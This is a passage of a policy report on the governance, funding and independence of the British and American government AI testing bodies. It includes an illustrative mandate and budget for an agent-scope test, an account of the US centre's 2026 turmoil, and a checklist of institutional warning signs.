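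UK AISI leads the project with guidance from an advisory board of seven outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser. The government's announcements don't explain who makes the final decision on a grant or when an adviser has to step aside. These rules matter because some of the fund's money comes from companies whose products the researchers may criticise. A researcher who found that OpenAI's safety method didn't work might worry about getting another grant from a fund that OpenAI helps pay for. Besides the funding, UK AISI needs OpenAI's and Anthropic's cooperation to test their models, which gives it another reason not to upset them.

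The advisers have industry ties too. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, though the government's list gives only his post at Carnegie Mellon University. Neither tie is evidence that anyone has influenced a grant. Alignment is a small field, and excluding everyone with a connection to a developer would leave few qualified reviewers. It would be more practical to publish the advisers' interests, keep advisers out of decisions that affect their companies, and let UK AISI spend a company's contribution without that company's approval. The Health Effects Institute uses similar rules to keep sponsors out of project selection.

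A pooled fund could pay several universities to work on the statistics of agent testing, but maintaining the finished test would still require a permanent body with its own budget.

### An illustrative mandate and budget for the agent test

The mandate below is an invented example for CAISSI, not a real bill. In Britain, a minister could give UK AISI similar instructions in a published letter, though a later minister could withdraw them.

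1. Duty. The Director shall develop, publish and maintain a general method for testing whether an AI agent stays within its authorised scope. The Director shall publish the first version within 18 months and update it at least once a year.
2. Boundary. Sector regulators shall define the authorised scope for the uses they regulate. The Director shall decide the testing method. The White House budget office shall settle any dispute about who does a task within 30 days.
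3. Outside research. The Director shall spend at least 15% of each year's money on outside researchers, including a team that checks the method independently.
4. Access. A company that sells an AI agent to a federal agency shall give the centre access to it at least 30 days before delivery and before any major change.
5. Publication. The Director shall publish test results within 60 days, without needing the developer's consent. The Director may withhold details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, but shall tell Congress what they withheld and why.
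6. Director. The Director shall serve for five years. The Commerce Secretary shall give Congress written reasons at least 30 days before removing a Director, and shall fill a vacancy within 90 days.
7. Reporting. By 1 March each year, the Director shall tell the authorising and appropriations committees whether the method is ready, who uses it, how much the centre has spent on it and why it missed any deadline.
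8. Money. Congress authorises $29 million over three years. The centre shall show this money on a separate budget line and may carry unspent amounts into the following year.

The access clause relies on the government's power as a customer, so CAISSI would not have to become a regulator. But a developer could avoid testing by not selling to the government.

The budget assumes six person-years of work in the first year, while the centre is hiring, and ten in each of the next two years. It uses the higher of the earlier cost estimates, $640,000 per person-year.

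| Item | 2028 ($ million) | 2029 ($ million) | 2030 ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, computing and equipment | 3.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 16.6 |
| Realistic copies of workplaces | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Outside research and the checking team | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Publishing updates and helping users | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Total | 7.5 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 29.0 |

The amounts for workplaces, outside research and user support are guesses, and a real budget would need quotes from suppliers. On these figures, the test would cost almost as much each year as CAISSI's entire current budget. Even if Congress appropriated the full $20 million a year in the CAISSI bill, the centre would have $9 million left in 2029 for its other work, slightly less than it has now.

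## How a named owner fails, and how to check

The US testing centre lost two directors between April and July 2026, reportedly had to stop publishing some of its evaluations, and came under closer White House control. Nobody abolished it or cut its appropriation, so a budget official who looked only at the spending tables would not have noticed anything unusual.

### The American centre's year

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over the centre in April and left after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House asked him to resign after realising where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, cites a Commerce Department official who said Fall's appointment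 had been interim from the outset. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The centre still had no permanent head on 8 November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

In May the Commerce Department removed details of the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, Transformer reported. The removal doesn't show that the agreements ended. On 2 June President Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring frontier models' hacking ability. The request to stop publishing came within days. According to the Hindustan Times, the pause was to last while the administration put the order into effect, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials behind the request.

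The halt was not complete. On 8 July CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model that anyone can download. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also on a Chinese model. This record is consistent with a halt that covered American models but spared most work on Chinese ones, though nobody has published the instruction.

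Members of both parties objected. On 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House in *CAISI Letter* (2026) to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing results helps American researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models. In August, Democratic Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Secretary to justify, by 1 September, the directors' departures, the removed documents and the blocked reports. He also complained that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, though the White House, in its own AI Action Plan, had told the centre to study them.

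After President Trump's "super intelligence" order, the centre took its second new name in 16 months, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's main web page for its AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September, but the AI Risk Management Framework listed on it kept its old title.

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two stories rely on different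 kinds of source, which makes the general picture more credible, but their details don't match.

| 2026 | Established publicly | Known only from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| April | Burns left and Fall replaced him | The White House forced Burns out over his time at Anthropic |
| May | The department removed details of the testing agreements | White House officials ordered the removal |
| June | The order gave classified testing to other agencies | Officials told the centre to stop publishing |
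| July | Fall resigned, and two reports on Chinese models came out | Fall's appointment was always temporary |
| Autumn | The centre changed its name | Its officials report to the White House |

### Lost independence or a route to influence

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could now change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, thought the administration was treating model safety as something to keep secret, to the detriment of privacy and consumer protection.

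Others expect the centre to gain attention and perhaps money. This is plausible, because the centre had little apparent influence on the export controls on Anthropic's model, and its staff may do better closer to the people who decide. A White House official gave The Information a similar reason, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

But an informal arrangement gives the staff no right to be heard, and Congress decides the appropriation. If Lutnick's invitation dates from April, the two White House officials were already helping to run the centre when it had to stop publishing. The centre could also gain influence while losing independence. For shared research, the loss would outweigh the gain, because a bank supervisor can't use a test method that only the White House has read.

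### Britain's institute and the companies' consent

UK AISI is much better funded than the American centre, and its results are easier to find. Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. Developers choose what the cards include, so this is only a rough measure of who found what.

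The British institute, UK AISI, is vulnerable because it can test models only with the companies' agreement, and the companies also have to deal with their own government. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Politico reported in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited two anonymous sources. UK AISI confirmed part of this in a letter saying that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when it came out.

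On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* treats this as the end of an American block on foreign testers, but The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access and that Narayan didn't name every model. He admitted that a country relying on "someone else's technology" can't assume any outcome is permanent. Even a short gap in access matters, because a model released during it can no longer be tested before release.

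The episode added to the debate about whether the institute still suits its purpose. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew. The government argues that the voluntary system works. In August, Narayan said that only the United States shared Britain's early access, and that he would consider compulsory testing if the present system stopped protecting the public (ITPro's *Reports*). By October he was promising to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that his plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

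### What a statute can and cannot protect

Calls for a "statutory basis" conflate two proposals. One is a law that would make the institute permanent, with fixed duties and a right to publish, but leave access to models voluntary. The other is a law that would compel developers to hand over their models.

Establishing the two bodies permanently in law would have prevented some of what happened in both countries. In February 2025 the British government announced that UK AISI would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech, although the minister insisted that its work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. If a statute had listed the institute's duties, he would have had to ask Parliament to change them. But a list written in 2025 might have left out AI agents, and ministers would then have needed a new law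 to add them. Supporters of a statute for the American centre also hope that stability would help it recruit.

Compulsion is harder to judge. It would help against a reluctant company, but Britain can't order the US government to let a model leave the country. A developer could also launch late in Britain or not at all.

The Pentagon's weapons testing office is a reason not to expect too much from either kind of law. The office has a legal duty to put its annual reports online. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced its staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). By August 2026 the office had put all its reports, including old ones, behind a login that requires a department access card. An official said that adversaries could use AI to build a profile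 of American weaknesses from the reports. Congress has not repealed the duty to publish, though that worry may be sincere. The statute did give Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross a specific duty to cite when they demanded an explanation, whereas Khanna could cite only a White House plan under which the AI centre was to publish "as appropriate".

### Common failures and their early signs

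The American centre already has part of the problem NASA had with its asteroid target. Its tasks include testing American and foreign models, managing agreements with developers and, in theory, coordinating other agencies' work on AI risks. According to FedScoop, Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it will eventually need about ten times its current funding to do them. An early sign of an unfunded duty is a new task assigned without new posts.

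Urgent testing can crowd out research even in a well-funded body. Suppose an owner has 20 technical staff who each work 48 weeks a year, or 960 person-weeks in total. If a pre-release test takes six people four weeks, it uses 24 person-weeks. With *m* models to test in a year, the share of time left for research is

1 − 24*m*/960 = 1 − *m*/40.

Testing ten models leaves staff 75% of their time for research, and testing 30 leaves 25%. Those are averages, and some months will be much busier. If three developers plan releases for the same month, 18 of the 20 staff are busy with tests. The June order makes this likely, because it asks companies to submit models up to 30 days before they share them with other partners, and the companies choose the dates. One early sign that testing is crowding out research is that the owner keeps reusing old tests because nobody has had time to write better ones.

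An owner's work can also drift towards its host's mission. When the Commerce Department reorganised the American centre in 2025, it made the centre industry's main point of contact and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) traces the change back to President Biden's term, when a planned working group on society and technology became one on safety and security. Oduro was involved in the debate herself, having pressed NIST to include bias in its safety work. Elected governments are entitled to change priorities, but drift becomes a failure when research that other agencies rely on stops and nobody tells them.

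An owner's dependence on the companies it tests is hard to see, because an owner that softens a report to keep its access won't say so. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article that favours UK AISI, the institute has no commercial interests and its staff often took pay cuts to join, but they work under strict non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders can look for two signs: access that comes later or with more conditions after a critical report, and repeated publications that criticise only companies whose models the owner could have tested without permission.

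Small teams are vulnerable to departures, since the person who leaves may be the only one who understands a test. The Associated Press reports that the American centre has lost staff but gives no number. Repeatedly appointing acting heads is an early warning sign, because an acting head is less likely to start a three-year project.

Naming an owner may also lead other agencies to stop their own work. In the earlier example, six agencies together spent $1 million. If a new owner spent $800,000, the six would spend only $200,000 and the total would stay at $1 million. If the owner spent $5 million, they would spend nothing. An owner with a small budget could therefore leave the country with no more research than before, and with fewer people elsewhere who know how to do it. If a regulator answers questions about AI agents by referring people to the owner, that is a sign that it has stopped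 its own work.

The opposite has happened so far in the United States, where some officials complained that the June order gave others work that the centre was already doing. Companies are also adding private checks. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that, under the September accord, they plan to have internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026 and want an independent committee to meet by 31 January. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would then have.

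### A checklist, applied to both bodies

The table covers the position in early December 2026. "Unknown" means that an outsider can't tell.

| What to check | Warning sign | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | No dated task that outsiders can check | No statute of its own and no duty to produce an agent test | Ministers set its tasks and can change them |
| Budget line | A ceiling, a loan or a one-off sum | A ceiling, plus a temporary loan from a government technology fund | Its own line, but no stated period for the latest increase |
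| Share of time spent on research | Falls as release tests increase | Unknown | Unknown |
| Publications | Nothing critical of a domestic or cooperating company | Two reports on Chinese models in July; AP says publishing has stopped | Findings appear in system cards; unpublished results unknown |
| Leadership | Repeated acting or interim heads | Acting head since July | Interim director appointed in September 2025 |
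| Staff | More departures than arrivals | Some departures; numbers unknown | More than 100 technical staff; departures since July unknown |
| Model access | Later, shorter or easily withdrawn | By agreement; current terms unknown | By agreement; interrupted for at least one model |
| Use of findings | Officials decide without them | Little visible effect on export controls | Works with the NCSC; effect on decisions unknown |
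| Requests from regulators | Months without an answer | Unknown | Unknown |
| Other bodies' research | Regulators stop theirs, or agencies duplicate the owner's | A separate classified process; effect on regulators unknown | Unknown |

Neither CAISSI nor UK AISI has a task with a deadline. CAISSI also shows clear warning signs on leadership and publications, and UK AISI shows them on access. Some signs matter more than others because they take longer to fix. A new director could fill CAISSI's vacancy within weeks, but a regulator that has given up its own research may need years to rebuild it.

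A legislative committee could fill most of the gaps without seeing any secrets. It could ask each owner for a quarterly report that lists person-weeks spent on release tests and on research, staff who joined and left, and the date of every regulator's request and reply. The report should also give the number of evaluations finished, published and withheld, and name the official who decided to withhold each one. If an owner finished 12 evaluations and published two, the committee would know to ask about the other ten, even if withholding them turned out to be justified.

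Owners can improve some of these numbers without improving the work, for example by splitting one report into three. An empty list of requests can also be a bad sign, because regulators may stop writing to a body that never replies. The committee should therefore ask the regulators separately what they needed and whether they got it.
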